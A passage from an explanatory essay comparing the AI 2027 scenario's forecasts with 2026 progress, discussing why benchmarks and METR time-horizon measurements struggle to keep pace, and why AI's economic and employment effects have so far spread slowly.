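The AI Futures Project estimated in February 2026 that progress was moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes all of 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90% in August. In November, after METR's report, they calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

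These percentages are less reliable than they look, partly because the forecasters graded their own predictions. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have raised the February figure to 75%. Progress on time horizons was either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace, depending on whether it is compared with the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error, or a corrected version.

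Even so, a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction was closer to what happened than the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters. People who expected fast exponential growth to continue have recently been less surprised than people who expected progress to slow. This counts against the idea that AI progress is inherently unpredictable, at least over a year or two. Vinge's stronger claim, that forecasts fail once machines surpass people, remains untested.

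### Whether experts can keep up

Experts have struggled to build tests as fast as AI passes them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, on which the best model scored 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores stall at around 93%, and companies no longer report them. Humanity's Last Exam, a harder replacement, appeared in early 2025, when the best model scored 13%. By April 2026 the top score was 45%.

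METR's time horizons have no maximum score at which to level off, but estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), Becker says METR's staff are "increasingly nervous" about the measurements they publish.

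Lee calculates that timing one programmer on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. The AI industry can easily afford that, but time is a bigger constraint. A 600-hour task takes a person 3.6 months of full-time work, and by then the length of task that AI can complete has doubled. At the current rate, AI will be able to complete 600-hour tasks in early 2028. From then on, by the time anyone finished timing a person on the longest task AI could complete, AI would be able to complete tasks twice as long.

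Evaluators can avoid this problem by estimating human times, as METR did for most of its November tasks. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested using the time a large team would take, since a team can finish a long project sooner than one person. Neither method is as reliable as timing a person. Experts can also recognise some achievements, such as a proof of a famous conjecture, without timing anyone. They will probably find it harder to tell how much better one very capable model is than another, and therefore whether progress is speeding up.

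Investigations also take time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, long enough for AI time horizons to grow by about 60% at METR's estimated doubling time. The experts could still follow what was happening, but the company had already advanced beyond what their findings described.

### The slower spread through the economy

Society has changed much less than the test scores, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adoption, which can move only as fast as people and organisations change their habits. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades as well.

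The employment figures fit this view so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million total layoffs and dismissals a month in the US. Companies may also avoid hiring instead of dismissing staff, which this count would miss.

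Forecasters predicted the small economic effect of AI better than its technical progress. Todd notes that most of them expected no large change in employment or output by now. By contrast, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing an analysis by MIT Technology Review, says that AI 2027 was largely right about revenue, data-centre spending and coding ability but badly wrong about social, economic and regulatory change.

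Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption applies less to an intelligence explosion than to the transformation of society, which depends on millions of organisations. Building superintelligence might depend on a few. AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change how they work.

Adoption may also be growing exponentially from a base too small to affect national statistics. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. That is about 0.1% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would pass 1% in late 2028 and 10% about two years later, so most of the increase would come in the last two years. If organisations adapt as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, revenue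 growth should slow well before revenue reaches 10% of world output.
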